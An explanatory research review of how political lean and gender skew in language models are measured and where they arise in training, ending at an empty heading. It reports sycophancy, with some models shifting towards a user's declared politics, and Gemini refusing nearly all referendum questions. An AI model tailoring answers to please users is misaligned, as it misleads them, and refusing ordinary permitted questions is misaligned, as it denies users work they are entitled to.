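A question's vocabulary alone can reveal the asker's politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for three closed ones. Among the closed models, the rate on multiple-choice questions was 20.9 per cent for GPT-6 Luna and at most 0.9 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

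Premises had a larger effect than loaded terms. A question about immigration might open with the pressure on public services or with the benefits to economic growth. Opposing premises moved the answers apart by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. Part of the premise effect is expected, because the two versions give the model different claims. A retrieved document supplies far more context than a premise does.

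Wording survey questions from the side favoured by liberal users moved answers by 0.74 points compared with neutral wording, while wording them from the opposite side moved answers by only 0.23. Törnberg and Schimmel found the opposite asymmetry, which is a good reason not to treat either pattern as a general property of language models.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* examined changes to the test that carry no obvious political message. For each of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, it sampled 300 combinations of language, introductory text, instruction wording, answer labels and option order, and gave the model the full Political Compass test with each combination. It repeated this for several personas and three levels of numerical precision.

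A model can appear politically biased just because it favours options in a certain position. One that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis, on a scale from −10 to +10. To cancel out such habits, the researchers reversed the order of the options, their labels, or both, and averaged the results.

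Language was among the strongest influences, often shifting a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Shifts of that size matter when comparing models, but they are much smaller than Gemma 3 12B's default economic lean of −2.73. A persona on the libertarian left in one of the 14 languages generally stayed there in the others.

The language of the prompt can matter more when a question concerns a dispute between speakers of different languages. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including territorial disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean islands. In such disputes, the models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt was written in. Changing the language altered more answers than presenting opposing arguments or reversing the question.

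The instructions given with a question can affect the result more than the question's language does. In one part of *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the models first wrote a free answer and then chose the option that matched it. Telling them to accept each statement's premise without applying a safety filter moved all 12 model variants towards the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. It also made them more likely to agree with a statement about racial superiority. The instruction seems to have increased agreement in general, which the Political Compass scores as a political position.

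When told to be centrist, Gemma 3 27B mostly softened its answers to economic statements rather than changing sides. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 61 per cent of these statements by default, but for only 21 per cent with the instruction. The share of its answers that pointed left fell much less, from 71 to 64 per cent.

### Questionnaires and referendums

The type of question can matter even more than its wording. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two Swiss tests. The first compared 66 models' answers to the election quiz Smartvote with those of 184 members of parliament. The second compared models' votes on 48 national referendums, held between March 2021 and March 2026, with the parties' recommendations. Nine leading models read a summary from the official information booklet before voting yes or no, but Gemini refused nearly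 all the questions in the main version of this test, which left eight models.

On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referendums, most models agreed more with the centrist Die Mitte (The Centre) and the centre-right FDP. The average correlation between how far right a party is and its agreement with the models went from −0.77 on Smartvote to +0.34 on the referendums, although the referendum correlation was not significant for any single model. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums.

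Agreement scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. Smartvote offers four answers, and a model that answers "rather yes" when a politician answers "rather no" still scores 75 out of 100 on that question. In a referendum, a yes against a no scores 0. The stricter scoring can lower agreement with every party, but it does not readily explain why the closest party changed.

Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will tend to disagree with them whatever its politics. Grok approved only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral only 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about as often as no, so a tendency to vote no cannot explain their results.

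The models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the result in 47 of the 48 referendums, many of which its training data probably covered. A model that reproduced every result would agree most with the parties most often on the winning side, so remembering results could determine which party a model matches, although Barmettler argues that it would not. Models matched the result about as often in referendums held after their release, which is evidence that they were not relying on memory, but Command A and Llama 4 Maverick had only eight such votes each.

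Models do not always move to the centre when tested on concrete proposals. The models that Chen and colleagues tested on parliamentary motions still sided mostly with the left, though those models were older and smaller, and a motion from one party differs from a proposal that has reached a national vote. The Swiss result is good evidence that a questionnaire can fail to predict votes, but weaker evidence that models are centrist in practice.

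The referendums also allowed a cleaner test of how language affects the answers, because the Swiss government publishes the same booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages for 98 per cent of the referendums, Llama 4 Maverick for 58 per cent and Mistral for 50 per cent.

### Longer interactions

A single question might also miss a position that a model takes only under pressure. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as the minimum wage and police cameras. Each scenario moved through a conflict, a choice between competing loyalties, a deadline, and an outcome that required some sacrifice. Three language models scored the political values in each response from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal) and judged how firmly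 it took a stance.

Pressure made the models take firmer positions but hardly changed their political lean. Firmness rose from 3.1 out of 5 for a direct question to 4.5 during the role play. The average change in lean from the first stage to the last was 0.61 points, and no model moved by more than 8.5 points.

The scores are less reliable than this pattern. The judges scored a deliberately balanced response at +15.5, so the scores in the 20s and 30s that most models received overstate their distance from the centre. The paper also reports three different overall scores for Grok, ranging from −7.8 to −22.7.

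This stability is consistent with the evidence on sycophancy, because no user in the scenarios declared a political identity. In Timoneda's conversations, where the user revealed one, DeepSeek and Mistral moved closer to the user's position with each statement. After the fourth statement, their replies tracked that position about three times as strongly as after the first. What the user discloses seems to matter more than the length of the exchange.

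### What survives the variations

No measured political position holds on every issue under every change to the test. The most consistent general finding is that larger models lean left on questionnaires when the asker is unidentified or politically neutral, and this holds across languages, option orders and ordinary rewording. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements on the Political Compass where agreement is right-wing and 20 where it is left-wing. A habit of agreeing would therefore push a model to the right, yet these models still lean left on this test.

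Some positions are also very stable. Five of Timoneda's six systems kept the same positions on climate change and Nazism whoever the user was. Alali and colleagues found that 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue kept the same stance under every method tested. No method changed any model's stance that the blockade of Qatar by four Arab states was unjustified.

Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves, at least when only neutral phrasing changes. Barmettler cites a finding by Sakhawat and colleagues that differences between models accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and phrasing for under 2 per cent. Comparisons are less reliable when the phrasing includes loaded terms, because some models respond to them much more than others.

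Changing how a test is given changes a model's exact score and often moves it to the other side of the scale. GPT-5 scored about −1.07 on Törnberg and Schimmel's version of the Political Compass, where −2 is furthest left and +2 furthest right. When a conservative Republican asked the same questions, it scored +0.47.

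## How gender skew is tested and which way it runs

Researchers test for gender skew with tasks that require a model to choose, guess or ignore gender. The direction of the skew depends on the task. Recent models make most characters in their stories female, but they name men more often when asked for famous people. Most rate a woman's job application slightly higher than an identical one from a man, yet several suggest paying her less.

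### Pronouns and occupations

The oldest of these tests use sentences with two occupations and one pronoun. WinoBias, a set of 3,160 such sentences from 2018, includes "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients". A reader who knows how offices work will conclude that "she" is the physician, but a model that links "she" with secretaries will choose the secretary. Each sentence also appears with the other pronoun. The test measures bias by how many more errors a model makes when the right answer goes against the stereotype.

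Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, cite a test in which GPT-4 got 26 per cent of the anti-stereotypical questions wrong and 8 per cent of the stereotypical ones. They suspected that WinoBias was already in the models' training data, so they wrote 15 new sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either person, as in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late".

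The study tested each sentence with the occupations in both orders and with both pronouns. A model that always picked the grammatical subject, or always picked the person with less power, would give the same answer for "he" as for "she". If the answer changes with the pronoun, the model is probably associating gender with occupation. The four models, all from 2023, were 6.8 times more likely to choose a stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose a stereotypically male one when it was "he". The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5 per cent of the time.

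The same models were right 97 to 99 per cent of the time when the sentence included names, such as "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse". They mostly relied on stereotypes when the sentence didn't indicate each person's gender.

Newer models still show the association, though less uniformly. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) checked which pronoun six small open-weight models assigned the higher probability and compared it with the one human annotators considered stereotypical. On three sets of sentences, the two matched in 51 to 73 per cent of cases, where guessing would give about 50. Gemma 2 9B matched least often and Llama 3.1 8B most often. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately on one of the sets, so even a thoroughly stereotyped model would not have reached 100 per cent.

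These tests measure stereotyping, not whether a model favours men or women overall. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that bias on WinoBias favours men in some professions and women in others, so the biases partly cancel out when averaged.

The link with stereotypes may also depend on whether the sentence is shown alone. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had popular open-weight models fill the gap in 360 sentences with either a masculine or a feminine pronoun. One sentence was "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". An unbiased model would choose each gender half the time. When the sentences were shown alone, the models' choices correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is.

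The researchers then added one sentence in front that used a pronoun for the customer. The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's, but the correlation with stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the answer. In 19 to 52 per cent of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the answer still depended on that pronoun after the researchers allowed for simple repetition. A stereotype score from isolated sentences is therefore a poor guide to what the same model will write within a longer text. The models are still not fair when the correlation disappears, because an irrelevant detail now affects which pronoun they choose.

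Most pronoun tests accept only "he" and "she". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also allowed "they" and recorded the most likely pronoun for each occupation in ten open models. For accountants, the most likely pronoun was "he" in eight models, "she" in Olmo 7B and "they" in Llama 70B. For cashiers, it was "he" in five, "she" in four and "they" in one. Llama 70B also favoured "they" for architects and carpenters, which a test limited to "he" and "she" would have missed.

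### Invented characters

A request for a story leaves the model free to choose the character's gender and does not reveal the purpose of the test. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models from Google, OpenAI and Meta to write the opening of a story about a character with a given occupation and to include the character's full name. They made the request 75 times for each of 106 occupations, always in a new conversation, which gave 7,950 stories per model. A program inferred each character's gender from the name and was right for 98.8 per cent of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked by hand.

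All ten models wrote mostly about women, typically in 65 to over 80 per cent of their stories. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. Chen and colleagues compared these shares with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each occupation seemed. The models' average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the labour statistics and 19 to 35 points below the ratings. Lawyers, whom people see as neutral or slightly male, were mostly women in the stories.

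The order of the occupations, however, stayed much as people imagine it. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The 106 occupations form 5,565 pairs. Gemma 2 2B had the highest agreement with the human ratings, at 0.74, which means that about 87 per cent of the pairs were in the same order. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.46, or about 73 per cent.

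A model can produce more female than male characters overall and still rank occupations along traditional gender lines, because the female share can rise in every occupation at once. Suppose a model starts with the invented female shares below, and training then multiplies the odds of a female character, p/(1 − p), by six in every occupation.

| Occupation | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
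| Carpenter | 10% | 40% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 80% |
| Nurse | 90% | 98% |
| Average | 47% | 73% |

The average moves from slightly male to strongly female, but nurses are still the most female group and carpenters the least, so τ between the two columns is 1. Because τ depends only on the order of the occupations, it doesn't reflect the narrowing of the gap between nurses and carpenters from 80 points to 58. The "same stereotypes" in the paper's title therefore means the same order of jobs, not necessarily an equally strong contrast between them.

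All ten models' rankings were closer to the human ratings than to the labour statistics. Chen and colleagues conclude that models reflect what people believe about occupations more than who works in them. The difference was small for some models, such as GPT-4o, whose figures were 0.57 and 0.54. They also suspect that post-training caused the surplus of women, because GPT-2 XL, which predates such training, put men in 82 per cent of its stories.

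*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining the range of text a model might have written, of which finished stories are only a sample. The user enters an opening such as "She decided to work as", and the tool replaces the first word with a range of male or female names and merges hundreds of continuations into one branching diagram. For a word that follows a male name, it can also calculate how probable that word would have been after a female one. In case studies of GPT-2 XL and the Apertus models, the tool revealed skews in the less likely continuations, which a reader of single outputs would miss. The case studies do not establish how common such skews are.

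The skew reverses when the person must be real, as when Kim and colleagues asked models to name public figures. A model can give a fictional lawyer any name, but it has to choose a record-breaking athlete from the people in its training data, where men may well get most of the coverage.

### Job candidates

Hiring tests use a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the experience, education and skills at random from real data, added names that signal gender and race, and had GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100.

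Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The gender gap was about three times as large among Black candidates (0.68) as among white ones (0.22) because the model gave Black men lower scores. If an employer accepted everyone with at least 80 points, about 35 per cent of applicants would pass, and a white woman's chance of passing would be 1.4 percentage points higher than a white man's.

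Women scored higher both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few. A stereotype would have favoured men in jobs with few women, so this looks more like a general preference for female candidates. An and colleagues later added four more models and published the study in *PNAS Nexus*. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models scored women higher.

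*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) measured decisions instead of scores. Thirteen models read real US job postings and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer invented candidates a phone screening. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a male name and the other a female name. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, had no measurable gap.

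Only the pairs with different decisions contribute to the gap. Claude 3 Haiku, which had the largest, accepted only the woman in 3,926 pairs and only the man in 1,137, so its gap is

(1,137 − 3,926) / 48,048 = −5.8 per cent.

The model from March 2024 treated the two candidates alike in nearly nine pairs out of ten. All four models from 2026 had gaps of less than 0.7 points, which suggests that the preference for women has weakened, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

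GPT-3.5 favoured women in one of these studies and men in the other. The studies used different résumés and prompts, and they also measured bias differently. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 accepted 91 per cent of the candidates, so any gender gap in its decisions depended on which few it rejected, whereas an average score reflects all the candidates.

The preference for women also appears outside English. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models scored the female versions 0.16 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference was significant for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, and it almost vanished when the researchers removed the name. It was largest for secretaries and smallest for nurses, both jobs that people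 associate with women, so stereotypes do not explain the pattern well. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite a test by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found a slight preference for women, and suspect that post-training meant to correct bias caused it.

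When a system compares two candidates directly, the order of presentation can matter far more than gender. In tests reported in *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o mini chose the woman in 54.8 per cent of pairs of a man and a woman, but it chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8 per cent of them.

The main exception to the preference for women comes from embedders, the retrieval models in RAG systems. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) used such models to select résumés. HR Dive reports that the models favoured female-associated names only 11 per cent of the time. A hiring system that retrieves a shortlist and then has a chatbot score it could therefore favour men in the first step and women in the second.

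### Pay

A model that prefers to hire women may still offer them lower salaries. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 120 real résumés under different names. They asked in separate conversations how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what salary to offer. Overall, the models were 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women lower salaries on average.

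The pay gap across all industries was under 3 cents on the dollar, but it reached 11 cents in Mistral's offers to consultants, the worst case. The average makes the hiring result look more consistent than it is. With gendered names and no extra instructions, the difference was statistically significant for only two of six models. The most extreme result came from a prompt meant to reduce bias, which made Llama 2 13B up to three times more likely to hire women.

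*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap on a larger set of 2,484 résumés. Five models estimated a salary for male and female versions of each résumé, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

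The male and female versions also described the candidates differently, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, because the researchers wanted to imitate how people often describe each gender. To separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the stated gender, they ran a second experiment on 300 résumés and four models, in which they swapped the descriptions but kept the line with the name, title and pronouns. For DeepSeek as an ordinary recruiter, the male name line raised the salary by 1.47 per cent and the male description by 1.03 per cent, for a total of 2.50 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, the male name line lowered the salary by 0.41 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and the male description raised it by 1.03 per cent.

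The male description raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the line with a male name measurably raised it in only four. This is good evidence that the models estimate higher pay in response to stereotypically male language, but weaker evidence that they estimate lower pay because of a woman's name alone. Gerszberg and colleagues changed only names and pronouns, so their result does point to such a penalty, though in older models.

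Two of OpenAI's older models appear in several of these studies, which makes it possible to follow one model from task to task:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | Women higher by 0.45 points | Not tested | An and colleagues |
| Phone screening, yes or no | Men ahead by 1.92 percentage points | Women ahead by 1.85 percentage points | Gao and colleagues |
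| Choice between a man and a woman | Not tested | Woman chosen 54.8% of the time | *Fragile preferences* |
| Salary, with different descriptions | Men higher by 1.4% | Men higher by 1.2% | Keita and colleagues |
| Salary, with the same descriptions | Not tested | No significant difference | Keita and colleagues |

The salary figures are for the ordinary recruiter. An employer who tested GPT-4o mini only on whom to interview would find that it favors women, but would miss that gendered descriptions affect the pay it sets.

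### Social circumstances in medical notes

A model may also infer a person's gender from how they live. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, tested this with 958 social histories from patient records at a French hospital. They removed the patient's gender and neutralised the French nouns that reveal it, so that "infirmière" (a female nurse) became "infirmier/infirmière". This left a list of facts about each patient, such as occupation, marital status and tobacco use. Nine open models then rated each patient's gender from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain.

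The researchers treated any departure from 4 as a possible sign of stereotyping. Their score for a model is the typical size of its departures, with a sign for their overall direction:

score = ± √( mean of (x − 4)² ),

where x is the rating, and the sign is positive if the ratings lean male and negative if they lean female. The largest possible value is 3. Llama 3.1 8B scored +2.25 and Llama 3.3 70B +1.65, so both often guessed "male" with confidence. The two Qwen 2.5 models mostly avoided guessing.

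The score mixes confidence with direction, so it can mislead when a model guesses male for some patients and female for others. Suppose a model rates 51 patients at 6 and 49 at 2. Its guesses are almost evenly divided, but it scores +2.0 because every rating is two steps from the middle. If two of the patients rated 6 had been rated 2, the score would be −2.0. The size of the score is therefore better evidence of how readily a model guesses than of how strongly it favours one gender.

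The associations behind the guesses are more informative. Ngo and colleagues reported them as odds ratios. A ratio of 3 means the odds of a "male" guess are three times as high when a given fact is present. Among the models that linked manual work with men, the ratios ranged from 1.4 to 17.6. Being a student raised the odds of a "female" guess more than fivefold. Most models also associated homemakers with women, and several associated tobacco and alcohol use with men.

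Nine university-age volunteers did the same task on 100 of the notes. Four mostly stayed neutral, while the other five relied on stereotypes, and the volunteers' associations resembled the models'. Many such guesses would be right, since most manual workers are men, but the test still counts them as stereotyping because the model could have answered "uncertain". In medicine, an unnecessary guess can do harm even if it is usually correct. In one example from Ngo and colleagues, a model suggested a menstrual problem for a patient whose record said he was male.

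### Baselines and categories

The résumé tests compare each candidate with an otherwise matching one of the other gender, so they need no assumption about how many women an occupation should have. Tests in which the model picks the gender need such an assumption. Kumar and colleagues used an even split, while Chen and colleagues used labour statistics and human ratings, as did Kotek and colleagues. The choice can change the result. Most nurses are women, so a model that made roughly half its nurses male would be balanced compared with an even split but skewed towards men compared with labour statistics.

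Nearly all these tests also treat gender as two categories. Kumar and colleagues left out "they" on purpose, to study how models encode the conventional pair. Among the hiring studies, only Gerszberg and colleagues went beyond two categories. In one part of their test, they used gender-neutral names such as Jordan and Riley, followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them".

The models generally rated the "they/them" candidates as the most qualified of the three groups, but showed no consistent preference for or against them in hiring. Llama 2 7B and Mistral offered them lower pay than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B offered them higher pay. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that some of the models may not have fully understood what "they/them" means on a résumé.

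## Where the leanings arise in training

Both leanings are already present in base models, and post-training strengthens them. The political lean matches the text that models learn from, which contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The gender skew is harder to explain, because Olmo 3 becomes more likely to invent women as post-training proceeds, although its fine-tuning data mostly associates the occupations in question with men.

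### Political content of the training data

Ceron and colleagues studied Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B because each was trained on a separate collection of text. The team randomly sampled roughly 200,000 documents from most of the datasets and 500,000 from the largest, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text.

Two language models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, in the United States sense. They were instructed to consider the document's vocabulary (such as "estate tax" or "death tax"), the policies it supported, and what it emphasised or left out. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document counted for that side. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label was used.

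All six datasets had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents:

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
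| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

The fine-tuning data had the widest gap, even though less than 3 per cent of it leaned left or right. Some of its most frequent topics have keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respect". Part of the left-leaning text may therefore be safety training, such as refusals to demean a group, rather than arguments about policy.

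### Errors in the classifier

The classifier was better at finding right-leaning documents than left-leaning ones. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones and 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from Olmo's training data, it found 89 and 81 per cent respectively. This difference cannot have created the gap, because the classifier missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents.

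A rough correction multiplies each share by the classifier's precision (the proportion of its labels that are right) and divides it by the recall. With the figures from the second test, the ratio for Dolma 3 becomes

(3.84 × 0.97 / 0.81) / (2.17 × 0.85 / 0.89) = 2.2,

up from 1.77.

Neutral documents are a greater risk because they make up about 94 per cent of Dolma 3. The gap between left- and right-leaning documents is 1.67 per cent of all documents. If the classifier mislabelled neutral text as left-leaning 1.8 percentage points more often than as right-leaning, those mistakes alone would produce the gap. In the news test, the classifier labelled 14 per cent of neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. Neutral news is probably harder to classify than most web pages, but the test on training documents included no neutral ones, so the error rate on ordinary web text is unknown.

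Mistakes of this kind would also affect the comparison between datasets. The gaps are fairly similar in percentage points, from 1.2 in Dolmino 3 to 2.7 in the Pile. If the same small share of neutral documents were mislabelled as left-leaning in every dataset, the ratio would rise most in the fine-tuning and preference data, where political text is rarest.

Two further checks make it unlikely that errors explain the whole gap. A different model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified documents as supporting or opposing specific policies, and could exclude those that took no position. Its labels showed the same general direction in all six datasets, and significantly stronger positions in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data on five of eight issues.

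The other check used the political leaning of news outlets. Of the documents that Ceron and colleagues could match to one of 94 outlets, 80 to 86 per cent came from left-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79 per cent) counted as left-leaning. The researchers call the check classifier-free, but they describe restricting it to documents that the classifier had placed on one side. Overall, the evidence for a surplus of left-leaning text is good, but the exact ratios are uncertain.

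### Stances in the data and in the models

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues: environmental protection, social welfare, liberal society (such as minority rights and gender equality), open foreign policy, free-market economics, spending restraint, limits on migration, and law and order. For each issue, the stance of a dataset is

(S − O) / (S + O),

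where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance is +0.5.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from election quizzes in seven European countries. They gave each model every statement in 72 versions, including paraphrases and reversals, and sampled 30 answers to each version. The average answer ranges from −1 (always against the policy) to +1 (always in favour).

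The correlation between data and model averaged 0.88 over seven pairings. It was 0.91 to 0.96 for the Olmo 3 versions, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its correlation was not statistically significant.

Each of these correlations uses only eight data points. For Falcon 2, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be moderate or almost perfect. The seven pairings are also not independent, since five of them involve Olmo 3.

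The choice of issues also makes a high correlation likely. The models generally supported the first four policies, which are left-leaning, and opposed the next three, which are right-leaning. Any two sources that lean left on all seven would correlate strongly. The 0.88 correlation therefore adds less than it might appear to the simpler finding that both the data and the models lean left. Law and order is more informative, because most of the datasets and most of the models had only a weak stance on it.

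The correlation also cannot show that a model took its stances from its own training data. The four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.93 or higher, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match Pythia's data about as well as its own. The models might share a pattern found in English web text generally, or developers might favour positions that are also common online.

The correlation would also stay the same if every stance in a model were half as strong, so 0.88 does not mean that the data account for 88 per cent of the lean. Ceron and colleagues did not retrain a model on rebalanced data, and they describe their result as an association.

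### When the political lean appears

The base version of Olmo 3 leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, although its stance was statistically significant on only six of the eight issues. The correlation between the model's stances and the data rose only slightly, from 0.91 for the base model and Dolmino 3 to 0.96 after fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes the pattern and post-training mostly strengthens it.

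Other researchers found less of a lean in base models. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), the base versions of three families of open-weight models scored around zero overall, and instruction tuning moved all three families to the left. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), models wrote policy recommendations for the United States. Most of the base models' recommendations leaned left, but the skew was generally milder than in chatbots.

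The type of test may explain much of the disagreement. A base model has had little training in following instructions, so it often answers the same question inconsistently, and its answers average out near zero. Writing a recommendation is closer to the text prediction that a base model does well, so a mild lean is easier to detect.

The three results are compatible if pretraining produces a weak lean and post-training makes it stronger or more consistent. These two effects are difficult to separate because a model that becomes better at answering questions will score further from zero even if its underlying preferences have not changed.

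### What reward models prefer

In one common form of preference training, developers first train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score. The assistant then learns to write answers that score highly. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model and learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The standard formula for the probability that answer A is better than answer B is

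P(A better than B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the marked preferences more probable.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this step could introduce a political lean. Earlier research had found that base models leaned right and moved left after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data was meant to make models helpful, harmless and truthful all at once. The team wanted to know which of these aims caused the shift.

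One study used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three publicly available reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was larger in the larger models, but they also had different training data, so size may not have been the cause.

Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used Pythia base models of three sizes and four sets of facts, which covered science, entities described on Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday knowledge. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models still scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, and the gap usually grew with model size.

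### Rival explanations

People who label preference data may favor answers they agree with. Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* reports that researchers suspected this had happened with three existing reward models. Labelers' opinions cannot explain the results of the models trained on facts, because the data for those models did not rank answers by personal preference.

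Political material among the facts is another possible cause. Fulay and colleagues searched for it using keywords and GPT-3.5, and found it in about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others. The lean remained after they removed those examples.

The data might also contain misleading differences in style. If false statements and conservative statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give low scores to both. To test this, the team trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written, but not for the other three datasets, so style may explain one of the four results.

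The test statements could account for some or all of the measured leaning. GPT-3.5 generated both the left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and the left-leaning ones may be more persuasive or closer in style to factual text. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements for quality but acknowledge that generated text can carry the biases of the model that produced it.

The results by topic offer only limited support for another possible explanation, that models trained on facts favour liberal statements because more of them are factually correct. For these models, the figures below add Fulay and colleagues' estimate of the general preference to their adjustment for each topic. A negative number means that liberal statements scored higher.

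| Topic | General preference | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.050 | −0.182 | −0.232 |
| Climate change | −0.050 | −0.016 | −0.066 |
| Taxation | −0.050 | +0.081 | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | −0.050 | +0.201 | +0.151 |

The models' lean on labour unions was more than three times as large as their lean on climate change, although facts settle much less of the debate about unions. If knowledge of facts were the main cause, climate change should produce one of the strongest leans. On taxation and the death penalty, the models preferred conservative statements.

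The remaining explanation is that the base model associated truth with liberal positions before reward training began. Communications of the ACM mentions this possibility, and the training data is consistent with it. All 12 models started from Pythia, whose training corpus has about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, by Ceron and colleagues' count. But this ratio does not establish that the base models associated liberal positions with truth. A more direct test would compare the probabilities that the original Pythia models assign to the two statements in each pair.

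### Later tests of reward models

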